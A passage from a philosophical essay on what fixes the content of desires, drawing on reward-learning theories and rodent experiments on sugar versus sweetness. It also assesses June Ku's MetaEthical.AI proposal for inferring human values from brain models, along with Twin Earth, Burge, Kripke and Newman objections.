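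The usual objection is that this makes every desire a desire for reproductive success. Selection favoured hunger, lust and the fear of snakes because they helped our ancestors leave descendants, so leaving descendants would seem to be the function of all three. The encyclopedia gives the example of sex, which people may want without wanting babies, even though babies may be what made the desire useful.

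Part of the reply is that the same reasoning would make reproduction the function of the heart. Biologists instead assign each organ the contribution that distinguishes it from the others, such as pumping blood. Hunger's distinctive contribution is getting food into the mouth, while the gut and the womb carry out later steps toward reproduction. A theory that gave all desires the same content couldn't explain why a hungry animal goes to its food bowl rather than to a mate.

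This answers the objection only in part. As Neander's antelope example showed, selection can favour a trait for every effect in a chain, so something else has to pick out one link. In people, beliefs can help. Couples who are sure that sex won't lead to pregnancy usually still want sex, and many take steps to prevent pregnancy. If their desire were for babies, that belief would remove their reason to have sex. We can't run this test on a rat, which presumably has no beliefs about conception, so for the rat we have to rely on the comparison with organs.

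Papineau's theory has more trouble with new desires. The encyclopedia's example is someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns. Nobody has wanted this before, so selection can't have favoured the desire for its effects. The theory also has trouble with the wish for rain tomorrow, which can't help bring about rain, and with the desire to smoke, which selection would not favour for getting people to smoke. Papineau can say that older desires and beliefs give content to concepts, which then combine into new desires. He would then have to explain why the desire to dance around the tree gets its content from its parts while the desire for food gets its content as a whole.

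### What the brain treats as a reward

The content of a desire can also depend on an animal's history of learning, which is much shorter than its evolutionary history. Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that an animal's desires determine which outcomes will reinforce its behaviour. Roughly, a state is a desire for sugar if getting sugar is what reinforces the animal's actions when it is in that state. Dretske doesn't require the outcome to have mattered to any ancestor, so an animal can come to want saccharin.

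Timothy Schroeder built a theory of desire on this idea in 2004. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes how such learning works. The brain estimates the reward it can expect, compares the estimate with the reward it receives, and uses the difference, called the prediction error, to correct the estimate.

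Suppose sugar is worth 10 to an animal that has never eaten from a white bowl and so expects 0 from it. When the animal finds sugar there, the prediction error is 10. If each error moves the estimate halfway to the value received, the animal now expects 5. Sugar at the next meal produces an error of 5 and raises the estimate to 7.5. If the bowl is then empty, the error is −7.5 and the estimate falls to 3.75. On Schroeder's theory, the animal wants sugar because representing sugar puts the 10 into this calculation.

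The theory explains a case that is a problem for the view that desires are dispositions to act. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason. The man doesn't seem to want the radios on, and Schroeder can agree, as long as the sound of a radio doesn't count as a reward in the man's brain. The theory also implies that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires if it could represent things and learn in the right way, which many people would find implausible.

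Pober argues that Schroeder and his later collaborator Nomy Arpaly identified desire with the wrong part of the calculation. On their theory, to want something is for the brain to treat it as a reward when it arrives. Pober identifies wanting with the expectation of reward that comes before it arrives. In his example, Marge has never tasted frog legs and is sure she will hate them, but she tries some and loves them. The earlier theory seems to imply that she had wanted frog legs all along. On Pober's theory, she starts to want them once her reward system has learned to expect something good from them.

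The two versions would sometimes imply opposite advice for a helper. Pober reports that the reward systems of people with addictions consistently predict more reward from the drug than it delivers. On his version, their desire for the drug is as strong as the predicted reward, while on the earlier version it is only as strong as the reward they get.

Neither version fully explains why a desire has its content. Both rely on the idea that the brain represents something as a reward, which assumes that the representation already has content. They may help researchers find which internal states carry utility in a decision algorithm, but researchers would still need a theory of content developed for perception to learn whether one of those states is about sugar or sweetness.

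### Rats that go off their food

Experiments can rule out some readings of "wants sugar" whichever theory is right. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats press a lever because they want the food it brings. The rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing and got another kind whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then gave the rats lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate one of the two kinds. When the rats could press the lever again, but got no food for it, those that had learned to avoid the earned pellets pressed less than those that had learned to avoid the free ones.

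Psychologists call this outcome devaluation. No pellets arrived in the final test, so unpleasant meals could not have discouraged the rats from pressing. They must have connected the lever with a particular food and pressed less because they no longer wanted it. This counts against the indifferent interpretation of the animal with the lever, on which it just likes pressing.

The result depends on how much training the rats have had. Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained for much longer kept pressing at about the same rate after the food had become repellent. Their pressing had become a habit, rather like that of the man with the radios, and does not show that they still wanted the pellets.

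Bernard Balleine and Dickinson later let rats eat their fill of a food instead of making them ill. The rats first learned two actions that earned two different foods, and then ate as much as they liked of one of them. When they could perform both actions but neither delivered food, they favoured the one that had earned the food they had not just eaten. Both foods contain calories, so a rat that wanted only calories would have had no reason to prefer either action. The rats might still have wanted a flavour, a texture or a particular nutrient.

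Balleine also trained hungry rats to press for an unfamiliar food and tested them when they were full. They pressed about as much as rats that were still hungry, unless they had previously eaten that food on a full stomach, so their desire for it didn't simply follow their bodies' current needs. They seem to have acted on a stored estimate of the food's worth, which they revised only by eating it when full. This fits Pober's version of the reward theory better than the original, since the rats acted on the reward they expected and not the one they would have received.

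These experiments show that the value of an outcome can change while the state that represents it keeps its content. In the bowl example, the utility of i1 falls, but i1 keeps the same content. Dretske's theory has to allow for this too, because making a rat ill doesn't change which food reinforced its pressing in the past.

### Mice that cannot taste sweetness

To separate the effects of sugar from those of sweetness, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, used mice that lack a protein needed to detect sweet tastes. These mice still developed a strong preference for sucrose (table sugar). Sucrose also released dopamine, a chemical involved in reward learning, in a part of the brain where tasty food usually has this effect. According to Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste*, the mice preferred sugar water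 to plain water within about ten minutes, but never came to prefer water with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener.

These mice can't have been seeking a sweet taste. Unlike sucralose, sucrose supplies calories and is a sugar that the gut breaks down into glucose and fructose. We can't tell from this comparison which of these differences the mice responded to, although De Araujo and colleagues concluded that the preference depended solely on calories.

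In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) gave mice a choice between glucose and acesulfame K, a calorie-free sweetener, at strengths the mice found about equally attractive. The mice drank from both bottles at a similar rate at first, but within 48 hours they drank almost entirely from the glucose bottle. Mice that couldn't taste sweetness also switched to sugar.

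Tan and colleagues then replaced the glucose with MDG, a molecule that resembles glucose but can't be used by the body for energy. Mice came to prefer MDG to the sweetener, as they had with glucose. They developed no such preference for fructose or mannose, though both contain calories. The mice therefore weren't learning to seek calories as such. *Dietary sugars* reports a similar result from another laboratory, where mice that couldn't taste sweetness learned to prefer glucose but not fructose.

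The explanation appears to be SGLT-1, a molecule in the gut wall that transports glucose and a few similar sugars. When it carries glucose or MDG, a signal travels along the vagus nerve to a group of neurons in the brainstem. When Tan and colleagues blocked the output of these neurons in six mice, the mice still chose sweet drinks over water but never learned to prefer sugar to the sweetener.

The route from gut to brain is less certain. *Learning of food preferences* reports several studies in which cutting the vagus nerve below the diaphragm did not stop animals from learning to like flavours paired with glucose. More recently, *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication* (Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues, 2025) found that glucose in the gut activates the frontal cortex through SGLT-1, the vagus nerve and dopamine. The case against calories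 rests on what the mice chose to drink, so it doesn't depend on the route.

| Result | Counts against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rats press less for a food that has made them ill | Wanting only to press the lever | Sugar, sweet taste, calories, a signal in the brain |
| Rats full of one food work for another | Wanting only calories | Sugar, a flavour, a signal in the brain |
| Mice that can't taste sweetness come to prefer sucrose | Wanting only a sweet taste | Sugar, calories, a signal from the gut or in the brain |
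| Mice prefer MDG to sweetener, but don't learn to prefer fructose | Wanting calories, or any sugar whatever | Glucose, whatever SGLT-1 carries, a signal from the gut or in the brain |

The experiment with blocked neurons suggests that at least two desires affect what an ordinary mouse drinks. It has a desire for sweet tastes from the start, and a sweetener satisfies that desire. The other desire takes a day or two of drinking to develop, and a sweetener doesn't satisfy it. Asking whether the mouse wants sugar or sweetness assumes that a single state explains its drinking, and an interpreter who accepts that assumption will be wrong about one of the two desires.

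The theories give different accounts of the second desire. For Papineau, it is probably a desire for energy, because sensing glucose helped the ancestors of mice by leading them to food they could use. If so, a mouse that fills up on MDG doesn't get what it wants. Dretske and Whyte would presumably count MDG as satisfying the desire, since it reinforces drinking just as glucose does. We can learn from the experiments what the circuit responds to, but we need a theory of content to decide whether responding to MDG is a mistake.

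### Dopamine and the desire for brain stimulation

The view that a desire is for whatever reinforces behaviour seems to have the unwelcome consequence that animals only ever want certain signals in their brains. Sugar reinforces drinking only by producing these signals, and the signals reinforce drinking even when there is no sugar.

Tan and colleagues provide some of the evidence. They gave mice two artificially sweetened drinks, one cherry-flavoured and one grape-flavoured, and made one of them sweeter. They then added clozapine to the less sweet drink. They had engineered eight of the mice so that clozapine would activate the same brainstem neurons as sugar. These mice took 18.1 per cent of their drink from the less sweet bottle at the start and 61.1 per cent afterwards. Among eight mice without the engineered receptor, the share rose from 19.0 to 21.4 per cent.

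Stimulating dopamine neurons has a similar effect. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports earlier work by the same group in which mice preferred sucralose to sucrose only when the sucralose was paired with direct activation of dopamine neurons. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their own brains.

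Researchers still dispute what dopamine signals. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys learning that a cue came before juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the cue instead, and their activity dropped if the juice failed to come. This pattern matches a prediction error. A pure prediction error indicates only whether things went better or worse than expected, so it couldn't distinguish a desire for juice from a desire for banana. But in 2017 Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory reported that dopamine neurons in rats also responded when one flavour of milk unexpectedly replaced another that the rats liked equally well, a change that a signal of value alone would not register.

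Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) went further and argued that dopamine in mice tracks the causes of important events rather than errors in predicting reward. Pober cites their paper and work by Kent Berridge as reasons to doubt that the dopamine system computes reward as Schroeder supposed, although he thinks the general idea that brains process and predict reward values is safe. *Putting desire on a budget* adds that changing an animal's dopamine levels affects how hard it will work for the food it prefers, but not which food it prefers when food is free. So the amount of dopamine is, at best, an indirect measure of how much an animal wants something, and inferring utilities from it would be risky.

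None of these findings removes the objection, since some signal must do the reinforcing. Whyte's partial answer is that a satisfying result must make the desire go away. Olds and Milner's rats kept pressing the lever, which suggests that the current didn't satisfy them. But Whyte's requirement wouldn't exclude an electrode that also switched off hunger.

Papineau can say that the signal hunger produces in the brain was useful only because it usually accompanied food, so selection didn't favour hunger for producing the signal. This is a good answer for hunger, but it keeps all of his theory's problems with desires that have no evolutionary history.

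Schroeder's theory allows a more direct reply. The learning signal makes a representation a desire, but the desire is for the thing represented. Olds and Milner's rats can't have wanted the current before they first received it, because nothing in their brains represented it. Once they had learned from it, they represented pressing the lever as rewarding, and then they wanted to press it. Similarly, Tan's mice came to want a drink with a certain flavour. On this account, a helper who implants an electrode gives the animal a new desire and then satisfies it, rather than satisfying the animal's desire for sugar.

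The reply assumes that the representations driving the learning are about sugar or a drink. If they were about the state of the brain, the objection would return. A creature that understands its own brain can provide evidence about which is the case. Suppose someone offered the mother of the man working abroad an electrode that would affect her brain, on demand, exactly as good news of him does. If she refused it and asked for a true letter, we would have a strong reason to think that her desire was about her son. An animal can't refuse the electrode for this reason, because it doesn't know what the electrode does.

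The reply should also allow that some desires are for internal states. Someone with an itch wants it to stop, and a drug that stopped it would do as well as scratching.

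## June Ku's proposal and whether the brain alone fixes content

June Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, aims to compute an ethical goal for an AI from human brains. It includes a theory of what brain states mean, which gives an answer for the animal that may want either sugar or a signal in its own head. Ku thinks the simplest minds represent only their own sensory states, and a creature comes to represent outside things by reasoning about what causes those states. On this view, meaning depends on how a state works inside the brain, whereas causal theories and teleosemantics also make it depend on the creature's surroundings or history. Philosophers call content narrow if what is inside the head is enough to fix it, and wide otherwise.

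### From a causal model to a decision algorithm

Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) assumes an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete, fine-grained causal model of the world, including the brains of adult humans. The model lists variables, the direct causes of each variable, and the probability of each of the variable's values given those causes. It also determines what would happen if someone intervened to set a variable to a particular value, an idea Ku takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

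The AI first looks for a brain's syntax, the states and rules of its decision algorithm before any of them has a meaning. The best algorithm for a brain is the one that does best on the criteria Ku lists in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*.

1. A mapping assigns a decision state to each brain state, and two routes always lead to the same result. We can let the brain run and then translate, or translate first and then apply the algorithm's rules.
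2. The algorithm compresses the brain's behaviour, so that it is a much shorter description of how the brain moves from state to state.
3. Its credences are coherent, and they fit the causal models that the brain itself represents.
4. Its choices serve its utilities. This includes higher-order utilities, which concern what to value or how to decide.
5. It explains as much as possible. Ku calls this ambition.

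A simple example shows what the first condition requires. A tiny brain has four physical states that always follow one another in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 1. An algorithm has two states, "hungry" and "full", and a rule that it always switches from one to the other. If we map the brain's odd states to "hungry" and its even states to "full", the two routes agree every time. If we instead map 1 and 2 to "hungry" and 3 and 4 to "full", the routes disagree when the brain goes from 1 to 2, because it stays "hungry" when the rule requires it to become "full".

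The other conditions are needed because agreement is easy to achieve. An algorithm with a single state that never changes is very short and agrees with any brain, but it explains nothing, so ambition counts against it. An algorithm with one state for every brain state explains everything, but compression counts against it because it is no simpler than the brain. Compression also counts against one of the odder interpretations in McGregor, timorl and Virgo's paper, which explains whatever a system does by the belief that any other action would ruin everything. That belief has to include a full list of the system's actions, so it is no shorter than the behaviour it explains.

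None of these conditions distinguishes sugar from saccharin, because both interpretations of the bowl use the same algorithm. Ku's theory of meaning has to handle that case.

Once the AI has the algorithm, it works out what the utilities would become if the brain made better decisions by its own higher-order standards, rather than adopting the utilities it finds. Ku first tried to extract those standards and apply them directly, but came to think brains were too messy for this. The later version simulates all the ways the person might continue, and gives more weight to continuations that are likely, satisfy the person's standards better and don't turn the person into someone else. A commenter asked how Ku could tell a distortion of someone's values from a change the person would welcome, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values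 that doesn't come from satisfying the higher-order standards.

Ku's proposal measures compression by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No computer can calculate this in general, so Ku would replace it with an approximation. The rest should be computable, though Ku describes the amount of computation as "super-duper exponentially exponential". About 42 per cent of the procedures in the code had an automated test, and these were mostly the easier procedures. The first version also ranked outcomes but not gambles between them, so it couldn't choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that this needed changing. The code takes the ontology of the world, the list of things that exist, as given.

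### From sensations to sugar

In Ku's theory, sense data refer to their own occurrence. The state that occurs when an animal tastes something sweet means, roughly, that this very state is occurring. Every other content is a logical or causal combination of such contents, such as "the cause of this taste and that smell".

Ku attributes the more complicated content to a creature when doing so explains its brain's dynamics and behaviour better than attributing content about sensation alone. One sign that the more complicated content is warranted is that the creature reasons by Pearl's rules for causal models.

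Suppose an animal has a credence of 0.3 that a bowl contains sugar and a credence of 0.1 that its keeper has given it a drug that makes everything taste sweet. It treats the two as independent and believes that nothing else makes things taste sweet, so its credence that it will taste something sweet is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37. It eats, and the food tastes sweet. Then it finds the drug's wrapper.

| State of the animal | After the sweet taste | After finding the wrapper |
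|---|---|---|
| Credence that it tasted something sweet | 1 | 1 |
| Credence attached to i1 | 0.3 ÷ 0.37 = 0.81 | 0.3 |

If i1 meant "a sweet taste", the drop from 0.81 to 0.3 would make no sense, because the animal is still just as sure that it tasted sweetness. The drop makes sense if i1 stands for a possible cause of the taste, because the drug is enough to explain the taste without it. An animal that reasons this way therefore has a concept of something beyond the taste itself. A simpler animal, whose i1 rises and falls with the taste whatever else it learns, would have only the concept of the taste.

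The same test applies to desires. If the animal's utility depends on i1, it is disappointed to find the wrapper, and a helper could give it something with sugar that the drug would not provide. If its utility depends on the taste, finding the wrapper makes no difference to it. The woman whose cousin forged letters from her son is like the first animal, because learning about the forgeries would change her beliefs about her son and upset her, even though the letters stayed the same.

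Ku's method would also consider how a brain would respond to every possible input, so the brain need not actually encounter a wrapper. But the method would assign no content about the outside world to a brain that could never reason in this way, however useful sugar was to its ancestors. Millikan holds that a frog's signal means food because food explains the success of its snapping, whereas in Ku's theory the signal would probably represent a pattern in the frog's own visual system.

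The AI next has to move from intension to extension, by finding out what the brain's expressions refer to in the actual world. According to Ku's summary, this step is needed to compare different people. Suppose Ann and Ben are at a party and both give a high utility to "I get the last slice of cake". Their internal expressions match, but Ann's is about Ann eating the cake and Ben's is about Ben eating it. An AI that compared only the expressions would find agreement. Once it replaces the expressions with the events they refer to, it finds a conflict, and it can then apply a rule for combining their preferences.

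### One device, two computations

Ku's procedure first finds the algorithm, then assigns meanings to its states. Oron Shagrir, a philosopher of computation, argued in 2001 that we can't always follow this order, because a physical device may carry out several computations at once, and the contents of its states determine which one we should count as the computation it performs.

His device takes two input voltages and produces an output voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To describe this as a computation, we have to group the voltages into 0s and 1s.

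| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If medium and high both count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0 and 1 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| high, high | high | 1 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 1 give 1 |

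Under the grouping in the third column, the device computes AND, since the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Under the grouping in the last column, it computes OR, since the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Both groupings satisfy Ku's condition that the two routes agree, and they are equally simple.

An animal might contain this device, with one input coming from its nose, the other from its eyes, and the output controlling its legs. If the legs move only when the output is high, medium and low voltages have the same effect on the rest of the body, so AND better describes how the animal decides to walk to a bowl. This reason for choosing AND doesn't appeal to content. Gualtiero Piccinini, who defends an account of computation that doesn't rely on meaning, has replied to Shagrir along these lines. Ku can give the same reply, because the conditions apply to a whole brain rather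 than one part of it.

The reply helps less if different parts of the body group the output levels differently. Suppose a high output makes the animal walk and a medium one only makes it salivate. The ambition condition then favours an algorithm with all three levels, from which we can recover both AND and OR, while compression may favour one with two. The choice depends on how much weight we give each condition, and the animal's physiology doesn't determine those weights.

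Some relabellings fail without any appeal to meaning. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere turns AND into OR, much as Massey's translation manual swapped "and" with "or". If we similarly read the numbers in the bowl example, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as degrees of doubt, the credences become 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. These add up to 2, but credences in mutually exclusive possibilities can't add up to more than 1, so coherence rules out this reading.

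I think Shagrir's argument is a good reason to relax the order of Ku's steps, but not to give up the proposal. An AI could score each algorithm together with the meanings its states would have, and keep the best pair. A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk similarly suggested that an AI might work out human values and find a place for them in its model of the world at the same time. Ku has described the code as a scaffold whose components could be replaced.

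### The thermostat and the demon

The same commenter had argued that desires function by interacting with their surroundings, so looking inside the head can't be enough to determine what they are about. The commenter's example was a thermostat, which might run a heater or an air conditioner.

Ku took this to be a causal theory of reference and replied with neo-descriptivism. On this view, a term has an intension, which determines its reference and doesn't itself depend on the outside world, so the intension is suitable for explaining what a brain does. Ku thinks an explanation that used the external reference instead would look like "spooky action at a distance", since a thing miles away would have to influence a nerve cell without any signal passing between them.

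The theory gives a fairly good answer to the commenter's cases. A thermostat doesn't reason about causes, so at most it represents how far its own spring has bent, and the observer isn't missing any further fact about heaters. But if the observer studied the whole algorithm of a human with a device wired to the brain's pleasure centres, they would find the same reasoning about food and children as in a human without the device, though someone who had used it for long enough might have lost some of that reasoning.

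The commenter answered that the disagreement lay elsewhere. Laplace's demon, a being that knows the position of every particle and can calculate everything that follows, would have no use for the concepts of belief and desire, since it could use physics to predict which button someone will press. So when Ku says that attributing some content gives a better explanation, the commenter asks, "better explanation for whom?" People need the vocabulary of belief and desire because they can't track particles, but Ku's AI has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model, which makes it very like the demon.

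Part of the answer is that the demon can still calculate which description of a brain is shortest, even if it has no need for a short one, so compression is not relative to an observer. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A theorem limits this dependence by showing that, for any two programming languages, the lengths of their shortest programs for the same thing differ by at most a fixed number of symbols. That number can be much larger than the difference in length between two interpretations of one brain, so the choice of language can affect which interpretation is shorter. Someone could even design a language that expresses a bizarre interpretation in a single symbol. Ku therefore has to choose a language, even without having to say for whom the description is short.

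The commenter would rather tell the demon to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality". This is attractive because it makes the person being helped the judge. But the demon can't learn a person's standards before it has interpreted that person. It could look for an interpretation under which the person would approve of the method that produced it, but more than one interpretation might pass that test.

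### Twin Earth and the man with arthritis

Most of the philosophical argument against narrow content comes from thought experiments in which two people are alike inside but seem to mean different things. In the best-known one, which Putnam published in 1975, Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. In 1750 no one on either planet could tell XYZ from H2O. Oscar, on Earth, has a duplicate on Twin Earth whose brain is in the same states as his. (Human bodies contain water, so an exact duplicate would require a different substance in the example, but another would work.) When Oscar says "water" he refers to H2O, while his duplicate refers to XYZ. Putnam concluded that meanings are not in the head.

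Ku's theory accepts the facts of the story. Both Oscars have a concept something like "the stuff that fills the lakes and causes these sensations", and it picks out different stuff because the planets differ. The question is whether what the two share should be called the meaning. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind whose work Ku refers to, includes both what they share and what differs by giving each expression two intensions.

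A word's primary intension determines what the word refers to in a possible world if that world turns out to be the actual one. Its secondary intension determines what it refers to in other worlds, given what it refers to in ours.

| Intension of "water" | In a world with H2O in the lakes | In a world with XYZ in the lakes |
|---|---|---|
| Primary, for both Oscars | H2O | XYZ |
| Secondary, for Oscar on Earth | H2O | H2O, so the lakes hold no water |
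| Secondary, for his duplicate | XYZ, so the lakes hold no water | XYZ |

Only the primary intension is narrow. It suits credences well, because in 1750 Oscar could have thought it possible that the stuff in the lakes was XYZ, and Chalmers has argued that credences attach to primary intensions. It is harder to say which intension suits utilities. Suppose Oscar wants his grandchildren to live beside water, and a helper can settle them on either planet. Twin Earth would satisfy his desire under the primary intension but not under the secondary intension, since there is no water there.

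In this case Oscar would probably not mind. But he would mind very much if he knew that a helper had replaced his wife, while he slept, with a duplicate he could not tell apart from her. People care about some things for the role they play and about others as particular individuals, and an expected-utility calculation must assign its credence and its utility to the same condition. Ku replaces an expression with its extension, which is what it refers to in the world, and this tends to favor the secondary reading. An AI that always used that reading would sometimes refuse Oscar a substitute he would accept.

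Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that the content of a person's beliefs also depends on how other people use words. In his example, a man with many true beliefs about arthritis tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints. If the man's body and experiences had been exactly the same, but the people around him had used "arthritis" for a wider class of complaints, some of which affect the thigh, what he told the doctor would have been true. Burge concluded that the man would then have had a different belief, because his community used the word differently.

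A defender of narrow content can answer that the man's concept was something like "the disease that doctors here call 'arthritis'". He accepts correction at once, and his disposition to do so is in his head. Burge's followers object that the man was thinking about a disease, not a word, and ordinary speakers do seem to think about things rather than the words for them. But Ku's theory allows a state to have a complicated content that its owner never puts into words, so this objection isn't decisive.

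What the man wants is a separate question from what his word means. If he asks a helper to cure his arthritis, a helper who goes by the word's extension will treat his joints and leave his thigh alone. He probably wanted the pain in his thigh to stop, and used the word only to ask for that.

### Names, error and ignorance

In lectures he gave in 1970, Saul Kripke objected to the idea that a description in the head determines what a name refers to. One kind of counterexample involves false beliefs. Most people who know anything about Kurt Gödel know only that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Suppose a man called Schmidt really did the work and Gödel stole the manuscript. If "Gödel" meant "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", these people would have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke thinks they would have been talking about Gödel and believing something false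 about him.

In the other kind of case, the speaker knows too little to single out the person named. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of people, but the name still refers to Feynman. Kripke suggested that a name refers to whoever was given it at the start of a chain in which later speakers learn the name from earlier ones.

Ku's theory allows descriptions to mention causation, so it can turn Kripke's suggestion into a description, such as "the person at the start of the chain through which I learned this name". Kripke worried that accounts like this might be circular, for instance if the description were "the man whom others call 'Gödel'" and the others relied on it too. Describing the whole causal chain avoids this problem. But most people may not have such a description in their heads, since few have ever thought about how names work.

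Ku's proposal helps here because it considers a brain's responses to all possible inputs, including those it never receives. If we told someone the story about Schmidt, they would most likely say that Gödel was a thief, not that Gödel was called Schmidt. An algorithm predicts this answer if it gives "Gödel" the causal description as its content, but not if the content is "whoever proved the theorem". However, the causal description is longer, which makes the algorithm less compressed. If very few of a brain's responses depend on the difference, compression might favour the cruder content, and the AI would then conclude that the person's concept of Gödel refers to Schmidt.

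### Brains in vats and scanned brains

In the opening chapter of *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam imagined brains that have always lived in a vat, connected to a computer that gives them the experiences of an ordinary life. He argued that when such a brain thinks "there is a tree", it is not thinking about trees, because it has never had any direct or indirect contact with them. Its word "tree" may refer to the computer states that produce its experience of a tree. For the same reason, its word "vat" doesn't refer to the vat it is in, so if it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is wrong.

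Ku's theory reaches much the same conclusion from the other direction. The brain in the vat runs the same algorithm as a brain in a body, so its concept "the cause of these sensations" has the same intension. In the vat brain's world, that concept picks out a state of the computer. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), Chalmers used a similar argument to conclude that the brain's beliefs are mostly true, because its world really is made of computation.

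Whether the brain gets what it wants depends on how much its description of the wanted thing includes. Suppose a woman in a vat wants her son to be well, and she has only ever known him through letters. If her concept of him were only "the source of these letters", the program that writes them would be her son. But she surely also thinks of him as someone who feels things as she does. If the program only chooses words and feels nothing, then nothing in the computer fits her concept, and she wants the welfare of a person who doesn't exist.

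A harder case, which may one day be real, is a brain that has been scanned and run on a computer. Ku agreed that such an emulation would probably substitute for a complete causal model of the brain. It would preserve how each state leads to the next, which is all that is needed to search for an algorithm, but not the brain's surroundings, which are needed for the move to extension.

Suppose we scan the mother of the man working abroad and run the scan in a simulated village, where a simulated son writes to her. The simulation now causes her states, but a man in another country caused the experiences she remembers. If the scan took place yesterday, nearly everyone would say that she still cares about the man. After 30 years in the village this is less clear, and Burge and others have argued that a person who moved to Twin Earth without noticing would gradually come to mean XYZ by "water".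 A description based on causes must therefore specify when they acted, and it isn't obvious that the brain's own reasoning settles this. A researcher who wants to help the original woman should connect the emulation to a model of her surroundings from before the scan.

### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held a view rather like Ku's. He thought that we know the outside world only as the cause of our perceptions, and that all we know about it is its structure, the pattern of relations among its parts. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this amounts to knowing almost nothing.

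Newman asks us to suppose we are told that there are three things outside, and that some relation holds between one of them and each of the others and in no other case. Any three things fit this description, for example a shoe, a lake and the Moon. A relation, in the mathematical sense, is just a collection of pairs, so "shoe and lake, shoe and Moon" is one. We therefore learn only that there are at least three things. The same is true of any structure, provided that there are enough things. Putnam's model-theoretic argument uses the same freedom to pair things off. Russell admitted to Newman that he had been wrong, and explained that he had always assumed that perceptions and their outside causes were connected in space and time.

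Ku's theory uses more than structure to describe the world, because it ties sense data to their own occurrence and relies on one definite relation, causation. Its success depends on whether "cause" in the brain's model refers to causation itself or merely to some relation that obeys the rules for causes.

The rules alone don't get us far, as the earlier record of 1,000 tastings happens to show.

| | i1 on | i1 off |
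|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 270 | 30 |
| No sugar | 30 | 670 |

The table is symmetrical. In a model where sugar causes i1, sugar has a probability of 0.3, and i1 comes on 90 per cent of the time with sugar and about 4 per cent of the time without it. In a model where i1 causes sugar, the numbers are the same with the two names exchanged. Both models satisfy Pearl's rules and fit the record perfectly, but they predict different results if someone switches i1 on with an electrode. The chance of sugar stays at 30 per cent if sugar causes i1, but rises to 90 per cent if i1 causes sugar. We know which model is true, and so would Ku's AI, because its model of the world includes the results of interventions.

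Lewis drew the same distinction in his reply to Putnam. Ku has the AI apply real causation from outside, instead of adding a theory of causation to the animal's beliefs and assuming that the word "cause" will refer to causation. A shoe that has no effect on anyone's tongue can't be the cause of a sweet taste, so to that extent the theory escapes Newman's objection.

We still need a reason to read the brain's own "cause" as causation. Ku's requirement that choices serve utilities provides part of one. An animal that presses a lever to get food relies on a connection that runs from the lever to the food. If we read its model backwards, so that food brings about pressing, the pressing serves no purpose. But this requirement excludes only relations that give bad results in the animal's choices. A relation that matches causation everywhere the animal looks but differs from it elsewhere would pass.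 To exclude that relation, we need Lewis's preference for natural relations or something very like it. Ku puts causal combination into the theory from the start. I think that is reasonable, but it is an assumption about interpretation that the brain doesn't supply.

Even with causation in place, "the cause of this taste" doesn't pick out one thing, because the sugar, the receptors and the keeper who filled the bowl all caused it. A creature with several senses can narrow this down by looking for what causes several sensations together. Suppose the keeper intends to serve sugar on half of all days, and sugar reaches the bowl on 80 per cent of those days. When there is sugar in the bowl, the animal tastes sweetness 90 per cent of the time and sees white crystals 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other. When there is no sugar, it never tastes sweetness or sees white crystals.

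- The receptors on the tongue produce the taste but have no effect on what the animal sees, so they are not a common cause.
- The keeper's plan causes both. But on the days when the keeper means to serve sugar, each sensation has a probability of 0.72, and the two occur together with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648, whereas they would do so with a probability of only 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.518 if they were independent. The plan leaves part of the connection between them unexplained.
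- Once we know that there is sugar in the bowl, the two sensations are independent, so the sugar explains the whole connection.

A description such as "whatever explains why this taste and this sight go together" therefore picks out the stuff in the bowl, which largely solves the distality problem for creatures that reason in this way. It helps less with the disjunction problem. Saccharin can also be white and sweet, so if the keeper sometimes serves it, the description fits "sugar or saccharin" better than sugar. A person can add the idea of a single kind of stuff, as Oscar perhaps did with "water". An animal that lacks this idea and has no way to tell sugar from saccharin would have a concept that covers both, and on Ku's theory a helper could fill the bowl with either.

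## When the brain's concepts do not match the true description of the world

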